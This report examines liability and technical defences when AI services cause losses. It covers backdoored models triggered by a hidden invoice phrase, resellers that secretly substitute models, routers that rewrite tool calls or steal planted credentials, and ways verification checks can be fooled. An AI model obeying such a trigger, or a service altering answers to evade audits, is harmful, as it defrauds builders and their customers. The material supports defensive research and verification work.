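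Intent is also the hardest fact for a victim to prove. Almost everything the public knows about who changed Grok's prompt comes from xAI, and even CrowdStrike, which had R1's complete weights, could only guess why the model behaved as it did. If compensation depended on intent alone, a provider would have a reason not to investigate its own models, because it could then truthfully say it knew nothing.

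It is more useful to ask what the provider could have prevented, which also bears on whether it was legally negligent. xAI could easily have blocked an unreviewed edit, and DeepSeek could have run a few thousand test prompts, but a developer with poisoned web data could have searched it diligently and still missed the poisoned documents. Making that developer pay would not have stopped this particular attack, so the case for holding it liable has to rest on something other than blame, such as its ability to spread the cost over all its customers.

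## Resellers and routers: measured cases of substituted models and altered answers

An intermediary can harm a builder without changing the provider's model, because it controls where each request goes and what response the builder receives. Researchers have used paid and free access to these services to measure what they received.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts and don't disclose where they send requests. The term excludes routers that publish their routes, such as OpenRouter. Customers of shadow APIs often find the official prices too high or live in places, such as China, Russia and Iran, where they cannot reach OpenAI's API directly.

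The researchers started with the code behind papers accepted at two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses and followed up any new ones until no more appeared. This led them to 17 services and 187 research papers that had used them. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed before the researchers finished the paper.

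### What three resellers delivered

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three of the services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers failed a fingerprint check, meaning that they looked more like another model's answers than the advertised model's. For example, one service charged 9 percent more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

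The largest fall in accuracy was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints passed the fingerprint check, so the fall doesn't prove that they were selling a fake Gemini. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount at all three, between 46.5 and 47.2 percentage points. A shared supplier or a common default in their software would explain this better than three separate decisions to cheat, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

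Some of the failed checks are also hard to explain as fraud. Two endpoints looked like a larger, more expensive model from the same developer than the one the researchers had ordered, a swap that would not save a reseller money. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, but it scored 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and a model that small should do far worse. Either the fingerprint test identified the wrong model, or the services sent different requests to different models.

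The researchers also tested the fingerprint method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The method wrongly flagged the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed substitutes 5 percent of the time. At that false positive rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one failure on average. Eleven failures are therefore strong evidence that many of these endpoints differed from the official ones, but weaker evidence of which models they ran.

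Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch "does not establish operator intent". If the operator is a reseller, for instance, its own supplier may have cheated it. They also don't extend their results to the 14 services they did not test. Price had no clear relationship with lost accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest one.

Substitution can make a provider's own backdoor checks irrelevant. If the invoice firm buys access through a reseller that sends the firm's invoices to a different model, the provider's scan doesn't cover the model that processes them.

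### Testing which model is answering

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the problem as a comparison of two probability distributions. A language model can give many answers to the same prompt, each with some probability. Call the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x P_claimed(y | x), and the probability that the service gives it P_actual(y | x). The service is honest if

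P_actual(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x) for every prompt x that the customer might send.

The customer sees only samples from each distribution. A tester therefore compares answers from the service with answers from a trusted reference to judge whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. The tester can use their own copy of an open model as the reference, but for a closed model the reference has to be the official API, which some customers of shadow APIs can't use.

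The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, models usually identified their family or developer but rarely their size. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt often made them give a false name.

Fingerprinting is more reliable. LLMmap, the method behind the 45.83 percent figure, sends a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the closest match in a database of known models. It can only identify models in that database, so it will match an unfamiliar substitute to the nearest known model.

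A tester can also train a classifier to recognise each model's writing style. In earlier research, such classifiers told different models apart about 98 percent of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish models from their quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, they were right about half the time, as random guessing would be. Benchmark scores barely differed between the two either, and a dishonest service can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

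Another test measures the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between two sets of answers. One version counts the positions at which two answers have the same token and uses that count as their similarity. Then:

MMD² = (average similarity between two answers from the service) + (average similarity between two reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between one answer from each)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets, say 1,000 times, and recalculates the result each time. If only 12 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the chance of seeing a difference that large between identical models is about 1.2 percent.

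Output probabilities give a stronger signal. A tester with a copy of the advertised model can compare its token probabilities with the API's, which can reveal even a quantised version. But many APIs don't return probabilities, and the same model's probabilities vary slightly across hardware. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to cheat, and they consider attestation by special hardware more promising.

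### When only some requests go to another model

A reseller can replace the model for only some requests. If it sends a random 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model, a tester who sends 50 queries has about a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of reaching the substitute at least once. On average, five of the 50 answers will come from the substitute.

But the tester doesn't know which five answers came from the substitute. Suppose the tester has a method that recognises half of the substitute's answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. In 50 queries, an honest service would produce 2.5 flags on average, and the cheating one about 4.8. Chance could easily produce that difference. With 400 queries, the averages would be 20 and 38, which are much easier to tell apart.

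Tests that compare whole sets of answers do badly when only some of the answers come from a substituted model, because the genuine answers dilute the difference. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its quantised version, the MMD test did no better than chance once the quantised share fell to 20 percent.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. The tester runs a copy of that model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer:

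z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the answer's t-th token, which is higher when the model assigned that token a lower probability. Hₜ is the expected surprise at that position under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is its variance. If the expected total surprise is 40 with a standard deviation of 6, and the actual total is 61, then z = (61 − 40) / 6 = 3.5.

The tester doesn't know the service's temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A substituted model makes a few answers much more surprising, whereas a higher temperature slightly raises the surprise of all of them. API-TAIL therefore picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

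The tester decides how many such answers are too many by running the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 ordinary combinations of settings. For each combination, the tester finds the count that batches from this local model exceed at most 5 percent of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the main tests, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on simulated mixtures of answers from an advertised model and a substitute. The table shows how often it detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, using default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

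| Substitute | 5% of requests, 200 queries | 10%, 200 queries | 10%, 400 queries | 25%, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

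With 200 queries, the method caught 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, model and request settings that the researchers tried. With 100 queries, the detection rate for the outside host's copy of the previous release fell from 69 to 41 percent at the same substitution rate. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes of computing.

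This test is worthwhile for a builder that uses an open model. A builder that uses a closed model such as GPT-5 can't run it, because the test requires the advertised model's weights. The last row of the table shows that a pass can be very weak evidence against substitution when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model.

These calculations assume that the service picks requests at random. They don't apply to a router that sends only requests containing the harvest phrase to another model.

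### Why honest services set off alarms

Two honest services can run the same model and still give different answers if they use different temperatures, repetition penalties, default system prompts, hardware, or software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with randomness turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

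A test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest companies. Mei and colleagues checked API-TAIL on 26 endpoints they considered honest, and its highest false positive rate was 6.9 percent. When they left repetition penalties out of the settings used to choose the threshold, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27 percent of audits that used short answers.

It also flagged one host in 79 to 99 percent of audits. That host openly adds its own system prompt to every request. The model was genuine, so this could count as a false alarm, but a builder might well want to know that someone else's instructions are affecting its invoices.

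Researchers disagree on what counts as substitution. Mei and colleagues accept a service as honest if it runs the model quantised to 8-bit weights, whereas Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed quantisation as substitution. If the invoice firm's contract names a model but doesn't specify its precision, the firm may detect a quantised version and still have no claim for breach.

An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the service for an explanation or stop using it, but it does not prove fraud. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining a fingerprint, a comparison of distributions and at least three benchmark runs, and also checking that an identifiable company runs the service. They advise repeating a few test queries every day or every few thousand requests, because a service can switch models after passing.

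A cooperating provider could make the test easier. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor gets access to each model once and trains an add-on that makes the model favour a secret set of words when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later count those words in the published summaries to check which model wrote them. But a service could take the summary from the right model and the answer from another, so the check alone does not show which model wrote the answer.

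### What 428 routers did with requests and answers

Substituting a model usually makes answers worse, but a router that rewrites an answer can control exactly what the builder's software does next. This matters most for tool calls, the structured instructions a model outputs to make software run a command, install a program or make a payment.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's requests through it. They ran every returned tool call in a sealed test environment to see what it did. They counted a router as malicious only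 if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones did it only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was running commands without human approval on certain kinds of programming project. These were working backdoors in commercial or public routing services, even if every model behind them was clean. Fifty test queries are almost certain to reach a substitute model that handles 10 percent of requests, but they would have found nothing wrong with the router that behaved normally for its first 50.

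The researchers also planted credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them. The original paper reports that 17 routers touched planted keys for Amazon's cloud service and one took money from a planted Ethereum wallet, which held less than $50. All of these routers were free. Secondary accounts give different totals. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 17, while *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* gives 18, presumably by adding the two figures. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* also lists the two findings separately.

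None of the 28 paid routers used the planted Amazon keys, but the sample is too small to show that paid routers are safe with credentials. About 4 percent of the free routers used the keys, and if paid routers did so at the same rate, a sample of 28 would contain none about 30 percent of the time. The sample is also too small to show how common malicious paid routers are, because one case in 28 fits a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 18 percent.

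The sample also came mostly from Chinese-language markets and left out routers that large companies use under contract, so its rates may not apply to those routers. Liu and colleagues would also have missed any behaviour that their test requests did not trigger.

Choosing a trustworthy router may not be enough, because routers can pass requests on to other routers. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other people's traffic soon began passing through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Builders see only the first router they connect to, so those whose requests passed through the decoys had no way of knowing it.

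Attackers can also compromise an honest operator's software. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A builder that runs its own router avoids unknown resellers but still has to trust the code it installs.

### Who could have prevented each harm

| Harm | Intermediary | Builder | Provider |
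|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model answers | could deliver the model it sold | could buy directly, or test the service | could sign answers together with the model's name |
| A router alters a tool call | could pass it on unchanged | could connect directly, or check actions before they run | could sign tool calls |
| A router uses stolen credentials | could leave them alone | could keep them out of prompts and files | cannot prevent it by signing answers |

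A router operator who deliberately changes "hold" to "approve" is most to blame for the $400,000 loss. But the invoice firm's customer may never collect from the operator, even with a right of recourse, because most of the shadow API services had no identifiable company behind them and some vanished within months.

Blame is harder to assign when the router's operator was honest but its supplier was dishonest or its software was compromised. The operator could still have vetted its suppliers and told customers who they were. A builder can't see past the first router, so it makes sense for that router's operator to be responsible for the ones behind it, at least to its own customers.

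The builder chose the router, and that choice is easier to prove than carelessness in training a model. If the invoice firm sent payment decisions through an unknown seller to save a few thousand dollars, its customer can show this from the firm's own invoices and settings. The firm would have a better defence if it had used an identifiable company under contract and still checked bank details in its own code. A firm in a country that official providers don't serve has fewer choices, but it could run an open model on its own computers.

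Software on the builder's side can catch some altered tool calls. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested a filter that let agents download only from approved websites and install only approved software. It blocked every altered command in their main test and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* found that none of four coding agents stopped altered answers without added protections, which helped only partly.

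If the provider signed its answers, as email services already sign messages, users could detect any change to them, though the router could still read them. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed tool calls.

Luo and colleagues built a prototype that signs only the parts of an answer that software acts on, because honest routers often reformat the rest. The builder's software treats a missing signature as a failure, so a router can't avoid the check by deleting the signature. In their tests, the prototype rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones. It added 0.0167 percent to the response time, or less than 2 milliseconds on a ten-second answer. The invoice firm would benefit only if the model returned its decision in a structured field that the signature covers, not in ordinary prose.

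The case for holding providers liable for not signing their answers is still weak. A builder can usually avoid the problem by connecting to the provider directly, and many shadow APIs resell access against the provider's terms. The case would be stronger against a provider that encouraged customers to use a particular router but refused to sign its answers, since signing appears to add very little overhead. If signatures became common, a builder that ignored them would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

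Signatures would also help after a loss. If the provider had signed "hold" and the firm's software received "approve", the firm could show that someone changed the answer after it was signed. A valid signature on "approve" would show that the router had not altered the answer, and the provider would have to explain it. But the signature would not show which weights produced the answer or whether they contained a backdoor.

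## Attested hardware and auditable inference: what a provider can prove

Attestation can fill part of the gap that signed answers leave. It is a signed statement from a processor about which code it is running and, in some designs, which weights. The invoice firm could use it to check the provider's server before sending an invoice.

### How attestation works

The processor sets aside an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Even the operating system has no access, so the provider's own administrators can't see inside. Xie and colleagues and Cai and colleagues describe versions of the following steps:

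1. The provider loads its serving program into the enclave, and the processor computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. The program loads the weights and checks that they have the expected hash.
3. The program creates an encryption key for its connections to clients.
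4. The client sends a random number. The processor puts this number, the program's hash and the connection key into a report, which it signs with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
5. The client checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the one it expected. Only then does it send the invoice, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The client also has to know which hash to expect. If the provider publishes the program's source code, anyone can build the program and compute its hash. Anyone can also compute the hash of open weights, but only the provider can compute it for a closed model. Cai and colleagues explain that the closed model's name then works as an alias for one fixed hash. The invoice firm could check that today's model is the one it used last month, so the provider could no longer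 update the model without the firm being able to detect it, but the firm would learn nothing else about the model.

### Running the whole model in an enclave

Cai and colleagues designed their version to guard against a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. An encrypted channel links an enclave on the main processor to a protected Nvidia GPU, which does most of the model's arithmetic. The processor hashes the core of the operating system as it starts. That core then checks the disk, so the provider can't swap in another program after the hashing.

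In a test of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU, protection cut output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9 percent, when the model handled 64 requests at a time. With a single request, the loss was 15.4 percent. Busy providers handle many requests at once, so their slowdown would be closer to the lower figure.

Newer hardware gives similar results if the operator configures it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, so they have an interest in the lower figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attestation itself added no overhead beyond that of running in protected mode.

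The client still has to trust the chip makers and the serving program. The backdoor could be in that program instead of the weights, and the processor would still hash and attest the program, so someone has to read its source code.

### AEGIS: sealing a router

AEGIS, built by Xie and colleagues, protects against a router operator who reads or alters traffic. Only the part of the router that handles prompts and answers runs in an enclave, while logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside. A small client-side program checks the enclave's hash and sends nothing if the check fails. The enclave then relays the request and the answer without changing either. Its list of permitted destinations is part of the hashed program, so the operator can't redirect requests to its own server.

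The operator also has to publish each version of the program in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, so it can't show one customer a clean version and run a different one for someone else.

In tests, AEGIS blocked every kind of router attack that Liu and colleagues describe, all of which worked on an ordinary router. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary router. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds.

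The code that handles prompts and answers is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to review. In a trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in it. One AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This is encouraging, though someone trying to deceive customers might hide a flaw more carefully.

AEGIS would have stopped a router that changed "hold" to "approve" when the harvest phrase appeared. But Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and its model are trustworthy, so if the model itself outputs "approve", AEGIS delivers that output unchanged.

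### Recording the work and checking samples later

Jin and colleagues argue that large models don't fit in an enclave, and that fine-tuning needs more memory still. Their enclaves had 16 gigabytes of memory. The B200 results weaken this argument for inference, but it still has force for training. Their system, AFTUNE, runs fine-tuning and inference on ordinary GPUs, then checks samples of the computation in an enclave. They designed it to catch a provider that skips training steps, substitutes a weaker model, poisons the client's data or makes up answers.

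The provider first publishes the hash of its base model. AFTUNE then divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and, in fine-tuning, a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client. The client later chooses which blocks to check. An enclave loads each one, compares the saved data with the hashes and repeats the calculation. The client learns only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret.

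If the client checks a share π of the blocks at random and the provider has tampered with k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

Checking 20 percent of the blocks would catch tampering in ten blocks about 89 percent of the time, but tampering in one block only 20 percent of the time. A provider that wants to avoid detection will therefore change as few blocks as possible.

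Recording slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11 to 36 percent and inference by 4 to 15 percent. Jin and colleagues also found that ordinary rounding differences during inference with 16-bit numbers were large enough to hide an attack, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers. Their default setup used 16-bit numbers, so the inference figures may not include the slowdown from the extra precision.

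After a loss, the invoice firm could ask for a check of every block behind the answer that approved the $400,000 payment, instead of relying on chance, if the provider had kept the records. Each answer from the two language models produced 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes of records, so the records for a year's 100,000 invoices would take up about 80 to 380 gigabytes.

AFTUNE can also detect when an employee adds backdoor examples to a client's fine-tuning data and removes them afterwards. When 10 percent of the examples were poisoned, checking a tenth of the input blocks gave a calculated detection rate of 97.8 percent. AFTUNE would not detect poisoned invoices that the firm itself had supplied.

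The client must trust the enclave and, more importantly, the base model. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider that publishes the hash before signing a contract with a customer can't have tailored the base model to attack that customer. But the harvest phrase would work against any firm that lets the model approve invoices, so publishing the hash early wouldn't rule it out.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

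A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular set of weights produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment that fixes the weights, much as a hash does. For each answer, it writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Random challenges then combine the equations into a few sums, which the client can check without the weights or a trusted processor. A false step in the calculation would almost certainly make the sums disagree.

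Jin and colleagues rejected this approach because earlier systems cost thousands of times as much as the inference itself. Costs have since fallen much lower. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for all 100,000 invoices would cost $6,400 a year, and proofs for only the 500 with new bank details would cost $32. The leading closed models are probably much larger, so proofs for them would cost more.

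Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic then released as open source. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg compares the two systems in detail:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which about 16 billion work on each token |
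| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What one proof covers | the whole reply | one token by default |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | about 18.8 MB |
| Keeps the weights secret | no | yes |

FlashProve's default could suit the invoice assistant, which may answer with a single word, if the invoice and instructions fit in 1,024 tokens. Sable is a poor choice for a closed model because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

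Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour slightly. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. A provider would have to serve that version to customers, because a proof about it doesn't guarantee anything about the original.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the normal server unchanged and proves only random samples of its work. The system can also commit the provider to its hidden prompts, so it could expose an unauthorised edit like the one to Grok's instructions. But its default settings let a provider replace almost half of the tokens in every answer without detection. Song designed it to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and says it does not prevent small changes to the output, though changing one word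 can be enough for theft.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another sampling method. Committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof in an older system. The method is faster because it opens only selected paths through the network, but this gives less assurance about any one answer.

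### What a customer can buy in 2026

Some companies already offer attested access. Xie and colleagues name RedPill, Phala and an open-source gateway from OpenGradient. They object that these gateways run larger programs that rework requests, and that clients can verify them only after sending their data. Other services run models in enclaves and let clients verify them before sending data, but clients can use only the models those services host.

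Attestable, a start-up launched in August 2026, offers cryptographic proofs. The company limits them to 16,000 tokens and describes its benchmarks as alpha results, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the consultancy noze.

Customers of the leading closed models generally don't have this option. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2026 that users currently cannot check whether answers came from the model the developer claims. Song makes the same point about closed models in general.

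### Why a matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor

Attestation shows that every customer gets the model whose hash the provider declared, but not that the weights were free of backdoors when the provider computed the hash. As Xie and colleagues write, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A cryptographic proof has the same limit. If a backdoor made the model answer "approve" to the thief's invoice, the proof would confirm only that the committed weights produced that answer.

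The table shows what each design could do about different causes of the invoice loss. The entries are based on how the designs work, not on experiments with this attack.

| Cause | Whole model in an enclave | AEGIS | AFTUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider planted a backdoor before publishing the hash | no help | no help | no help |
| An outsider poisoned the base model's training data | no help | no help | no help |
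| An insider changed the weights after publication | detects it | no help | detects it if the client checks an affected block |
| A router changed the answer | prevents it | prevents it | detects it if the provider signs its records |

### Linking an audit to the model that answers

To cover the first two causes, an outside auditor has to examine the weights, which it could do in an enclave on the provider's machines. None of the three designs includes such an audit, though their parts could be combined to support one.

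The auditor would write a testing program, and the provider would load both it and the weights into an enclave. The processor would attest to the auditor that it was running the agreed program. The program would hash the weights, run the tests and release only the results. The auditor would sign a report that ties the results to the hash and publish it in a log like the one AEGIS uses.

Before sending an invoice, the firm's software would request an attestation from the provider's server and compare the hash of the model's weights with the hash in the auditor's report. A match would mean that the model answering was the one the auditor had examined. The hashes would differ if someone had altered or quantised the weights since then, and the software would withhold the invoice. The attestation should also cover the serving program and the provider's standing instructions, because a backdoor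 in either would not change the hash of the weights.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes something similar for governments. Developers would commit all versions of a model, along with their training data, to an independent body without revealing them, and would need approval before using a system. Committing the training data would help in investigating poisoning, because investigators could later check that the data they received was the data the developer used.

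### Objections and replies

The provider owns the machines, so it has the best opportunity to attack the enclave physically. Song notes that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing. Xie and colleagues cite research that broke Intel's enclaves in this way. Anyone who extracted a signing key could attest to a model that wasn't running. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues guarantee protection against such attacks. Attestation is therefore weakest against a determined, dishonest provider, and much stronger against a router operator renting a cloud server or an engineer with only remote access to the provider's machines.

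Frequent updates are a practical problem, because any change to the weights produces a new hash and the old audit no longer applies. AEGIS limits the problem for routers by keeping the parts that change most often outside the enclave. Clients can also accept a new version if someone they trust has signed it. For model weights, the auditor should sign, since relying on the provider's signature would mean trusting the provider again. A provider could also keep an audited version available for customers that handle payments while others move to the newest one. Those customers would get improvements later, which seems reasonable for a system that approves $400,000 transfers.

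A provider can keep its weights a trade secret during an audit, because a hash doesn't reveal them and an enclave can keep them from the auditor. Providers also have their own reasons to use this technology. The security firm Irregular worked with Anthropic on a white paper about using it to protect weights as well as users' data. The serving program is harder to keep secret, because Cai and colleagues' design requires its source code to be public. The auditor could instead read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash, but customers would then have to trust the auditor's reading.

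If attestation raised the invoice firm's $30,000 annual bill by 3 percent, the firm would pay another $900, plus the cost of the audit, which all users of the same version could share. Hardware may be a bigger obstacle than price. Song points out that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a provider that relies on them would have to move its audited service to other hardware. Cryptographic proofs cost far more per answer than attestation, so it makes sense to keep them for risky or disputed payments.

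The audit can also miss some backdoors, as scanners did in the tests with weight access, and a signed report could make a builder careless. The firm should still confirm new bank details by phone, even if the audit finds no backdoor.

Even a failed audit would leave useful evidence. If the firm had stored the attestation for the invoice that triggered the backdoor, it could show which weights processed that invoice, and the provider couldn't blame a later update. The firm would also know the trigger phrase by then, so an auditor could load the weights with the same hash and run the invoice with and without "settled under harvest terms", which is far easier than searching for an unknown trigger.

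## Standard API contracts: what a builder can recover from a provider

Suppose the invoice firm can prove that its provider's weights contained the backdoor. It has repaid its customer the $400,000 and wants the money back from the provider. Standard contracts generally cap the provider's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. The firm paid $30,000 in that period, so it would usually recover at most 7.5 percent of its loss, and it could easily get nothing.

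### What the standard terms provide

Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publish terms that apply to any business that opens an account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists them as effective from 17 June 2025. They were still in force in November 2026. The OpenAI entries below come from the agreement OpenAI published in May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026) records a newer version in effect since 1 January 2026, and its extracts show the same cap and excluded losses. AWS (2026) last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. Its rule on benchmarks is in separate service terms, which AWS (2026) updated on 11 May.

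| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | none ("as is") | it will materially match its documentation | none ("as is") |
| Excluded losses | indirect and consequential loss, lost profits, lost data | indirect and consequential loss, lost profits | indirect and consequential loss, lost profits, the value of the customer's content |
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault |
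| Cap lifted for deliberate wrongdoing | only where the law requires it | yes, and for gross negligence | for EU customers, yes, and for gross negligence; elsewhere, where the law requires it |
| Provider covers outsiders' claims about | intellectual property | intellectual property | intellectual property |
| Builder covers outsiders' claims about | its inputs, and use that breaks the rules | its application, its content, and use that breaks the agreement | any use of the service, and disputes with its own users |
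| Limits on testing | no reverse engineering or duplication | no reverse engineering, model extraction or bypassing of safeguards | no reverse engineering; benchmarks allowed on conditions |
| Governing law | California, or Ireland for most European customers | California, or Ireland for most European customers | Washington State, Luxembourg for most European customers, others elsewhere |

Google Cloud similarly bases its liability cap for paid services on 12 months' fees. According to ConductAtlas, Google disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows and must give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service.

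### Why the firm may not even get $30,000

To recover any amount up to the cap, the firm must first show that the provider did something it is liable for. Under Anthropic's terms, the firm would struggle to identify a broken promise, because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. OpenAI's promise that the service will match its documentation is more useful to the firm. If the documentation describes a model that puts the builder's instructions above text in a document, a model that obeys a phrase in white letters doesn't match it. OpenAI could reply that no language model follows instructions perfectly, and that its agreement makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses the output.

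The firm could claim negligence instead, but Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI caps each party's "total liability under the agreement" and doesn't mention negligence. The firm could argue that a negligence claim arises outside the agreement, so the cap doesn't apply. A court might well reject this, since the dispute is about a service OpenAI supplied under that agreement.

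Whether a loss is direct or consequential may matter more than the cap. All three contracts exclude consequential loss, and none defines it. In *Lewis Jorge Construction v. Pomona Unified School District* (2004), the California Supreme Court distinguished between losses that flow directly and necessarily from a breach and secondary losses that depend on the particular circumstances of the contract or the parties. The provider would argue that it sold text, and that the firm lost the $400,000 only because it had connected that text to a payment system. The firm would answer that a wrong payment is the natural result of a wrong approval. The provider probably has the better argument, because it sold a general-purpose model and may not have known what the firm used it for. The firm's argument would be strong if the provider had sold a payment assistant. If the provider's argument succeeded,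 the firm could recover only its direct loss, which might be no more than the price of one bad answer.

The private user's $3,000 claim for lost files has the same problem. It is far below the cap, but Anthropic lists lost data among the excluded losses, and AWS excludes the value of the customer's content, including files that the customer's own users upload.

Where the cap applies, it limits the total for all claims. If the thief used the harvest phrase against ten of the firm's customers and each lost $400,000, the firm would recover at most $30,000, or 0.75 percent of the loss. A firm that had opened its account two months earlier and paid $5,000 would have a cap of $5,000. The cap also shrinks when the provider cuts its prices, although the payments at risk stay the same size.

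Even a good claim for $30,000 may not be worth bringing. Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes to private arbitration, and for US customers an in-person hearing would usually be in San Francisco. OpenAI's agreement requires whoever starts the case to pay the filing fees. Hiring an expert to examine a model could easily cost more than the firm stands to win.

### Indemnities can send the bill back to the builder

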